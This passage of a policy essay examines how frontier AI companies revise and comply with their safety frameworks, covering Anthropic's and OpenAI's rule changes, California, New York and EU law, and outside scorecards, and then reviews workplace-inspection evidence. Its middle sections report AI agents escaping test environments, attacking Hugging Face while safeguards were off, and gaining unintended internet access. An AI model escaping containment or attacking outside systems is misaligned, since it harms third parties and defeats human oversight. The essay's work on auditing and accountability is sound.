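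The Responsible Scaling Officer also has too many roles. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves model releases, oversees compliance and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. Staff can report suspected breaches to someone else, and the board must approve changes to the policy. Still, an auditor should ask for a dated, written record of each interpretation, because an interpretation made after the event can make a breach count as compliance.

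### When a company rewrites the rule

In Marlow's uplift trial, people with the model succeeded about 3.7 times as often as those without it. The threshold for requiring safeguards was a twofold increase, so Marlow had to install them. If Marlow raises the threshold to a fourfold increase before the next audit, the same result will no longer require safeguards. Marlow could then remove the filter and still comply, even though the model is as capable as before.

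Rewriting a rule can also be sensible. After finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It explained in its log of changes that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is reasonable, since testing carefully matters more than testing on time. But the new rule also allowed a dangerous ability to go unnoticed for twice as long, and a compliance review would not count that as a drawback.

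The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions, and Anthropic has since adjusted some of the details:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless competitors lack similar safeguards | No general duty to pause; delay if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong safety argument |
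| Protection against theft of weights by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
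| Public account of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The change to the research threshold shows how hard it can be for an outsider to judge a revision. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one. It had published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, so it was not simply hiding the problem. But if a later review found that Anthropic's models had not crossed the new threshold, that would not show they were still below the old one.

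Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one careful company pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that experience led it to regard detailed safeguards for distant capabilities as too rigid, and to think that burdensome consequences had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

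Williams and Freund accept much of this, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused a scandal. They also worry that competitors will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

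The argument from competition is strongest for a full pause, which could make a company lose its position. It is much weaker for promises that require little sacrifice. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have given a competitor the lead. Version 3.4 does require approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the danger from other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This rule is good for auditing because an auditor can check whether the approval exists.

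A company can also do more than its framework requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause. The announcement is evidence about how the company behaves under pressure, but a framework without that commitment gives outsiders less reason to expect the same decision next time.

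OpenAI's main framework had changed before 2026. The first version, from December 2023, included "low" and "medium" risk levels, and OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for both persuasion and biological and chemical risks. The April 2025 version dropped those two levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in the work, and persuasion was no longer among the risks OpenAI tracked most closely. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI had also dropped a promise of a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk.

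The April 2025 version also let OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Coggins and colleagues see this clause as support for the view that companies will race to the bottom without regulation. The conditions make the clause better than an unrestricted exception, and an auditor could easily check for the announcement. But if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be stronger and still be weak. In 2026 OpenAI added its second framework, written around legal requirements, so a reader of any OpenAI audit now needs to know which document the auditor used.

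Other companies have loosened their wording with less explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed the firm wording of several commitments to "may", according to Stelling and colleagues. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, removed the thresholds. One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

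Anyone comparing audits from different years should check which version of the commitment applied to each, then test the newer model against the older version. If the model passes only the newer version, the clean record reflects a change in the commitment. Anthropic makes this comparison easier than most labs do by publishing marked-up copies of its revisions.

### What happens before release

A company can keep every one of its precise promises and still pose a danger that they don't cover. The most important gap is the period when a company uses a new model internally but has not released it. During that time, staff may give the model access to code, computing power and the training of its successors, with weaker safeguards than those on customer use.

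Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He said missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some of that year's incidents, but did not say which ones (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test where its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its monitoring also failed to flag what they were doing.

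Testers have good reason to switch off safeguards in some tests, because they can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards normally would. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in one set of incidents involving Claude, a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access they should not have had. A commitment that covers only the version customers get would not apply to such tests, so a useful one would state who may switch off a safeguard and what must contain the model while it is off.

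Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. If Anthropic determines that one could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The weakness is that the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination. If staff begin using a model on March 1 and Anthropic makes its determination on April 15, it can comply fully by publishing the analysis on May 15, after 75 days of use. An auditor should ask for the date of first use, the date of the determination, and the evidence Anthropic had in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on its review process before internal deployment, where a stronger commitment could take effect.

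A policy can also cover too few kinds of risk. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not help with cyberattacks. An auditor who used only this policy would have no hacking threshold to check, even though hacking produced several of the year's most serious incidents. Separate Anthropic documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy, so those are worth checking too.

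Frameworks also leave a gap around the speed of AI development, because they mostly deal with one model at a time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 roadmap that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research, and it planned to propose a framework for this by January 15, 2027.

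### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turned part of this voluntary system into law. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish and follow a framework that includes how they manage risks from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches. The European Union relies on its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act.

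| | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; fines of up to $1 million per violation | No, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
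| EU Code of Practice | In operation for companies that sign; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria; assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | No compliance audit, but outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to change a rule quietly. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require the reasons to be good, but outsiders at least learn that the rule has changed. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives officials some information about models that the public cannot see.

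SB 53's penalties are small. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, and critics have already alleged breaches. The law may encourage vague wording, because a company that promises to test every model for 200 hours can be fined for stopping at 150, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is much less likely to be fined. The EU's Code reduces this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

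None of the three regimes requires an outsider to check whether a company followed its framework. The EU Code comes closest by calling for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Until such requirements take effect, a company under these regimes can largely decide whether to have a compliance review and which promises it covers.

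## Checking whether companies kept their commitments

The main laws leave compliance reviews optional, so most of the public record on compliance comes from researchers, campaigners and journalists with no inside access. They compare what a company promised with what it has published. Their findings are useful, but a company's score can depend on how much it chooses to publish.

### The promises to the White House

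In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and marking AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

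The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, and worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 23%, because it lists Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another, but both are lower than the averages for the other seven commitments.

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an item if it had published no evidence of meeting it. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, so a zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. If all 16 companies kept a promise to restrict access to their weights but only four said so publicly, the average for that item would be 25%. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about weight security, since a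 detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security items, so some disclosure must be possible.

The gap between the best and worst areas is also partly due to the scoring method. Many companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Some companies that mostly don't develop models got zero for failing to describe how they protect weights. A fairer comparison includes only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all major developers. They averaged 74% overall but only about 44% on weight security, still their worst area.

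Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had all joined the same US government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company's score can therefore overstate what it did as well as understate it.

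The scores also don't show that the promises changed companies' behavior. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect.

### Grades and trackers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents and a survey, which five companies returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, each expert weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

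| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
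| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four received lower grades, one received a higher grade and three stayed the same. Some of the drops may mean little. OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points. Since the winter, the institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which could explain part of its drop.

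The index also measures things other than kept promises. One indicator tracks the Seoul commitments, but another records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep every promise it made and still do badly on the second indicator. The experts graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, so a poor grade there does not independently confirm SaferAI's low scores.

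The experts' comments are more informative than the letters. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. That seems a fair reading of the pledges, but weakening a pledge doesn't mean a company broke it.

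Grades like these also go out of date quickly. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but its evidence cutoff was about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The commitments made in Seoul are easier to check. Companies had to publish a framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, nevertheless includes Meta and xAI. Both can be right, because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project checked whether the company had done everything it promised.

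More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, still had no published framework. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai clearly broke its commitment, since anyone can check whether the document exists. Commitments about what happens inside a company are much harder to check.

### Disputed and admitted breaches

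In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had violated its framework, which SB 53 had just made binding.

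OpenAI denied this, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and explained its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

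OpenAI may be right about what the rule meant, but it should have published its interpretation before the release, when nobody could suspect it of choosing one to fit the model. How it handled uncertainty is harder to defend. In 2025, OpenAI had added biological safeguards to a model because its tests could not rule out danger. For this release, it had only indirect tests of autonomy, yet it decided it could do without the safeguards.

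The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and there appears to have been no public ruling on the allegation since. The allegation is best treated as unresolved, not as a breach or a clean result.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over incidents in which its models had acted without proper safeguards (Barmann, 2026). The introduction to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, not on GPT-5.3-Codex. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and, weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

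No court has yet tested these claims, and a complaint presents only one side. If the state proves them, they would be much more serious than a dispute over wording. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after its agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Companies have also reported their own lapses, such as the late and incomplete tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2024. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either problem. As with counts of misuse, ranking companies by published lapses would favour those that never looked for any. It is more useful to ask how serious the lapses were and whether the company fixed them.

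### How serious is a lapse?

Late paperwork is usually the least serious kind of lapse, because the test or safeguard it describes already exists. Lateness matters more when someone needed the document to make a decision. For example, if a risk report arrives a week after a release, executives approved the release without it.

The seriousness of a skipped test depends on what it would have found. If a test had a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, a company that skips it runs a 10% risk of releasing a model with that ability and no safeguards against it. A badly run test creates a similar risk.

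A missing safeguard leaves people exposed as soon as anyone can use the model. An auditor should record how long it was missing and who had access during that time, including staff and AI agents inside the company. The Midas Project alleges a lapse of this kind with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputes that there was one.

A simple count hides these differences. Suppose Marlow and a competitor, Harrow, have the same 20-item framework and would be equally risky if they followed all of it. Marlow meets 18 items and Harrow meets 14:

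| Type of item | Number in the framework | Added yearly chance of a serious incident for each one missed | Missed by Marlow | Missed by Harrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and records on time | 12 | 0.1 percentage points | 0 | 6 |
| Tests before release | 5 | 1 point | 1 | 0 |
| Working safeguards | 3 | 5 points | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | | **2 missed, 6 points added** | **6 missed, 0.6 points added** |

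Marlow has the better compliance score, at 90% against 70%, but its lapses add ten times as much risk. The weights are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. Even if a skipped test were only as bad as a late report, Marlow's lapses would still add more risk as long as one missing safeguard was worse than five late reports.

Harrow's six late reports may still matter, because they could be a sign that the company is disorganised and will soon miss something important. That would justify inspecting its safeguards more closely, but not ranking it below a company whose filter is already missing.

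A weakness of the White House scores is that all 30 items count equally. Seven concern public reporting and three concern the security of model weights, so a company could gain more than twice as much from publishing reports as from protecting its weights. The experts behind the AI Safety Index can make the most important things count more, but each does this in their own way, which makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

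Homewood and colleagues consider three responses to a lapse: carrying on as normal, delaying certain steps until the company complies in key areas, and delaying them until it complies in all areas. They favour the second for companies that want more than a minimal review. This is sensible, since a missing filter should delay a release but a late record should not. The company should decide which areas are key before the review, because afterward it will be tempted to call an inconvenient area minor.

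### What outsiders cannot see

Weight security illustrates the limits of outside checking. Neither the White House study nor the Future of Life Institute's assessment shows whether a thief could copy a company's best model. Companies published little about weight security for the study to score. They also rarely disclose what they invest in it, so the institute could not assess that investment. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

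Even a government can have trouble getting information from an AI company. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to the state's complaint. If that is accurate, a watchdog group with no legal powers is unlikely to find out more.

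A compliance reviewer could see much more, with the company's cooperation. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, and they argue that a review would also give people outside the company a more credible account than its own statements. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what others have released, so evidence that a competitor is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to rush. A review could also help the company's own board, which may know little about daily practice and otherwise depends for information on the managers it is supposed to oversee.

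These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from financial auditing and other fields rather than AI companies. Homewood and colleagues also describe five difficulties, some of which could make a review misleading.

The most direct problem is that a review may reach the wrong conclusion. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, particularly if the client also pays for other services. A reviewer without enough information or expertise could make mistakes in either direction. The large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but little knowledge of frontier AI, while organisations such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience of compliance work. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. This would fill the gap in expertise but could make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

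Employees may hold back too. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially if a release goes ahead. There is also a legal reason to stay silent, because a review could show that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, which could help someone prove negligence. Private interviews and anonymous surveys would help with the fear of retaliation but less with financial incentives, so a reviewer should compare what staff say with test logs and access records.

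Vague commitments are also hard to check. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers could say they cannot determine whether the company complied with one. Reviewers should do this routinely, because a report that lists 18 commitments as kept and two as impossible to judge is more useful than one that counts all 20 as kept.

Reviews also create a security risk, because a reviewer who sees how a company protects its weights could leak the details or store them carelessly. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by logging which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviews take money and managers' time too, which is a heavier burden for a small developer than for OpenAI or Google.

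In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer with access to internal records could have established facts that outsiders could not, including when OpenAI first wrote down its interpretation of the rule, whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the results of the autonomy tests, and which safeguards were running on release day. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if the interpretation was months old and the tests were reasonable, but if staff had written it in the week of the release, after learning that the safeguards were not ready, the Midas Project would have a much better case.

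## Whether inspections reduce injuries: the workplace evidence

Even if a reviewer settled every question about GPT-5.3-Codex, the answers would show only what OpenAI did, not whether outside checks make a company less likely to cause harm. No one appears to have studied this at AI companies, but researchers have studied it in factories, warehouses and nursing homes, where government inspectors can order changes and impose fines. Two studies that used random selection suggest that an inspection cuts injuries by roughly 4 to 10%, but other studies have found much larger effects or none.

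### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces where problems have already been reported. In fiscal year 2015, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made 19,293 visits in response to accidents, complaints and referrals, and 16,527 planned ones (Li and Singleton, 2017, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*). Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than uninspected ones, even if inspections reduce injuries.

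Comparing each workplace with its own past avoids this problem but can make inspections look effective when injuries fell by luck. Suppose 100 factories are equally dangerous, but by chance 50 have a bad year with 14 injuries each and 50 have a good year with six each. Inspectors visit the 50 that had a bad year and change nothing. The next year, chance again decides which factories have a bad year, so those 50 average 10 injuries each. That 29% fall could easily be attributed to the inspections. Comparing the visited factories with the other 50 makes the visits look even more effective, because injuries at the unvisited factories rise from six to an average of 10.

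This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. An AI company that calls in auditors after its worst year for incidents will probably have fewer incidents the next year, whatever the auditors do.

The effect can be large in real data. Li and Singleton studied workplaces whose injury rates put them at the top of OSHA's inspection list. Over four years, the group's average rate of cases serious enough to cause time off, restricted duties or a job transfer fell by about half, from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 full-time workers. Only about 30% of these workplaces had received a planned inspection in the relevant cycle. Even if each of those inspections had cut injuries by 20%, the group's average would have fallen by only about 6%. A general decline in injuries explains some of the rest, but the rate for all workplaces in the data fell much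 less, from 7.3 to 5.7.

Inspections can also distort the injury count. Inspectors often find gaps in an employer's injury log and order better record-keeping, which makes the injury rate appear to rise. In congressional testimony, the economist Levine (2012) described an extreme case from the late 1980s. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

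### Random inspections in California

Random selection solves the first two problems, because a firm's bad luck last year doesn't affect whether it is inspected. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace regulator picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' logs, because an inspection gives firms no new reason to change how they record claims.

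Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 16% for injuries and 8 to 40% for costs, converted from the original logarithmic scale. The larger fall in costs could mean that inspections prevented more of the expensive injuries, but the intervals overlap, so chance could also explain it. The improvement appears to have lasted at least five years, the longest period the team examined.

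The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses or closures. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for employment runs from a 0.5% loss to a 5.8% gain, but the one for sales runs from an 8.4% loss to an 8.8% gain, so a serious loss of sales remains possible.

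Levine called the design a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation, but the U.S. Department of Labor classed it as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The department's description is more accurate because, although the regulator chose the inspected firms at random, the researchers did not have the list it chose them from. They instead built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size, and some of those firms might have been picked for an inspection that never took place. Still, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

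The study also covered only single-site firms with at least 10 employees, in high-hazard industries in one state. The average firm had 34 workers. The study could not measure whether the mere possibility of an inspection made other firms safer.

### The federal lottery

The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal program. Under Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and ranked them by injury rate. It put about 3,500 of the worst on a primary list and roughly 7,000 more on a secondary one. When a local office could not visit every site on its list, OSHA's software picked some at random for unannounced inspections.

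*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% fall. Serious injuries were those that kept a worker off the job for at least a day.

The 9% figure is adjusted because the lottery did not fully determine which sites were inspected. Within four years, inspectors from the program had visited 78% of the sites selected in the lottery and 28% of the others, a gap of 50 percentage points. The selected sites had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than the others, according to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. Dividing 3.5% by 0.5 gives a rough effect of 7% per inspection, and the researchers' fuller calculation gives 9%.

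Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that funded the study, reads it more cautiously. It relied on the main analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces over four years. Being picked in the lottery cut serious injuries by 3%, or 4% at the sites inspectors visited. The 4% figure corrects for picked sites that were not inspected but not for unpicked sites that were, so it is probably too low. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Like the California study, this one found no significant effect on business outcomes.

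Inspections look cheap even at the cautious estimate of 0.8 serious injuries prevented per visit. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400, so the government spent about $4,250 for each injury averted. At 2.4 injuries per visit, it spent about $1,400. Neither figure includes what employers paid to fix the hazards.

Li and Singleton studied the same program by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for inspection, rather than by using the lottery. In one cycle, workplaces with more than 15 cases per 100 workers went on the primary list, while those just below 15 usually did not. Workplaces on either side of the cutoff should be almost equally dangerous, but those above it were far more likely to be inspected. They estimated that an inspection cut the rate of cases involving time off, restricted duties or a transfer by about 20% in the following calendar year. They found no significant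 effect on total recorded cases, on cases involving time off alone, or in later years.

| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in injuries | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold Ventures, effect of being picked | Sites picked and passed over by the lottery | 3% of serious injuries | Four years |
| Arnold Ventures, effect of a visit | The same, corrected for picked sites that got no visit | 4% of serious injuries | Four years |
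| Johnson and colleagues | The same, also corrected for visits to passed-over sites | 9% of serious injuries | Five years |
| Li and Singleton | Sites just above and just below the cut-off | About 20% of cases with time off, restricted duties or a transfer | One year |
| Johnson and colleagues, cut-off check | Sites just above and just below the cut-offs | About 22% of serious injuries | One year |

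The estimates near 20% and the 9% estimate may both be right. The larger estimates cover a single year at sites close to a cut-off, while the smaller one averages five years across the whole lottery. An effect that starts strong and then fades would fit both, but the California results don't show this, so it is unclear how long an inspection reduces injuries.

### Choosing where to inspect

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so which ones they pick matters a great deal. OSHA's inspection lists relied on injury rates from two years earlier. Some of the listed workplaces had merely had a bad year, so their injury rates were likely to regress to the mean.

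Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to test two other approaches on the program's past data. OSHA would inspect either the sites where a model predicted the most injuries or the sites where an inspection should prevent the most injuries. These sites can differ because some managers respond more to inspections than others. Either approach could have prevented up to about twice as many injuries on the same budget. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that this would have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade and almost $1 billion in benefits to society.

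OSHA has not tried this in the field, so the gain is an estimate. The estimated gain remained when the researchers trained their models only on data that OSHA would have had at the time. The estimate also depends on the assumption that sites left off the new lists would not become careless. To check this, Johnson and colleagues compared sites just above the cut-offs that escaped inspection with sites just below. The sites above had faced a much higher risk of inspection, but their later injury rates were no different. However, OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived. Managers who did not know about the threat could hardly respond to it, so the check provides little evidence about the effect of a threat that everyone knows about.

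### Reviews of the wider evidence

Two reviews reached rather different conclusions about how much inspections help. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, found 23 usable studies. In the short and medium term, injuries either fell slightly or did not change. Two studies found larger falls over more than three years, one of them 23%. The reviewers rated the evidence as low to very low quality and called for large randomised trials, which they thought a national regulator could easily arrange. They also reported workers' doubts about inspections, including a concern that employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead inspectors.

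The Cochrane review's long-term result conflicts with that of Li and Singleton, who found an effect only in the first year. The Cochrane finding came from non-randomised studies and Li and Singleton's later estimates were imprecise, so neither settles whether inspections reduce injuries in the long term.

The newest synthesis, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), combined 12 studies of injuries and found a 25% lower risk at inspected workplaces. That average should not be taken as a forecast, because almost none of the variation between the studies was due to chance and most of them were observational. The two most recent of the 12, which include the federal lottery study, gave a combined reduction of 11%. The review found no study of whether inspections prevent occupational diseases, so the evidence is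 mostly about accidents that happen quickly and often.

The estimated effect of inspections has changed over time, even when measured with the same method. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, Gray and Mendeloff (2005) found that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost work time by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline.

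### Penalties

Inspections that lead to a citation or penalty appear to reduce injuries more than those that don't. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, narrowed almost 12,000 search results down to 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health's summary, *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), they found strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. A workplace's first inspection improved compliance much more than later ones did.

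*A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reported that injuries in Pennsylvania manufacturing fell by 19 to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty, while inspections without one had little effect. The results suggest that inspections had become more effective again since the 1990s.

These comparisons can't show whether the fine itself reduces injuries. Inspectors impose fines where they find serious violations, so sites that aren't fined may have had few hazards to begin with and less room for injuries to fall. When Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, replaced "received a penalty" with "had a serious violation" in their analysis, the results were very similar. To separate the effect of the fine from the effect of finding the violations, a regulator would have to find the same violations at two groups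 of sites and fine only one group.

The penalties were also small. In Li and Singleton's study, an inspection added about five citations and $6,156 in penalties on average. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high penalties worked and low ones did not, and others in which inspections were more effective when they included a formal order to fix something. Inspectors save large fines and formal orders for worse problems, which weakens both findings.

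### Publicity

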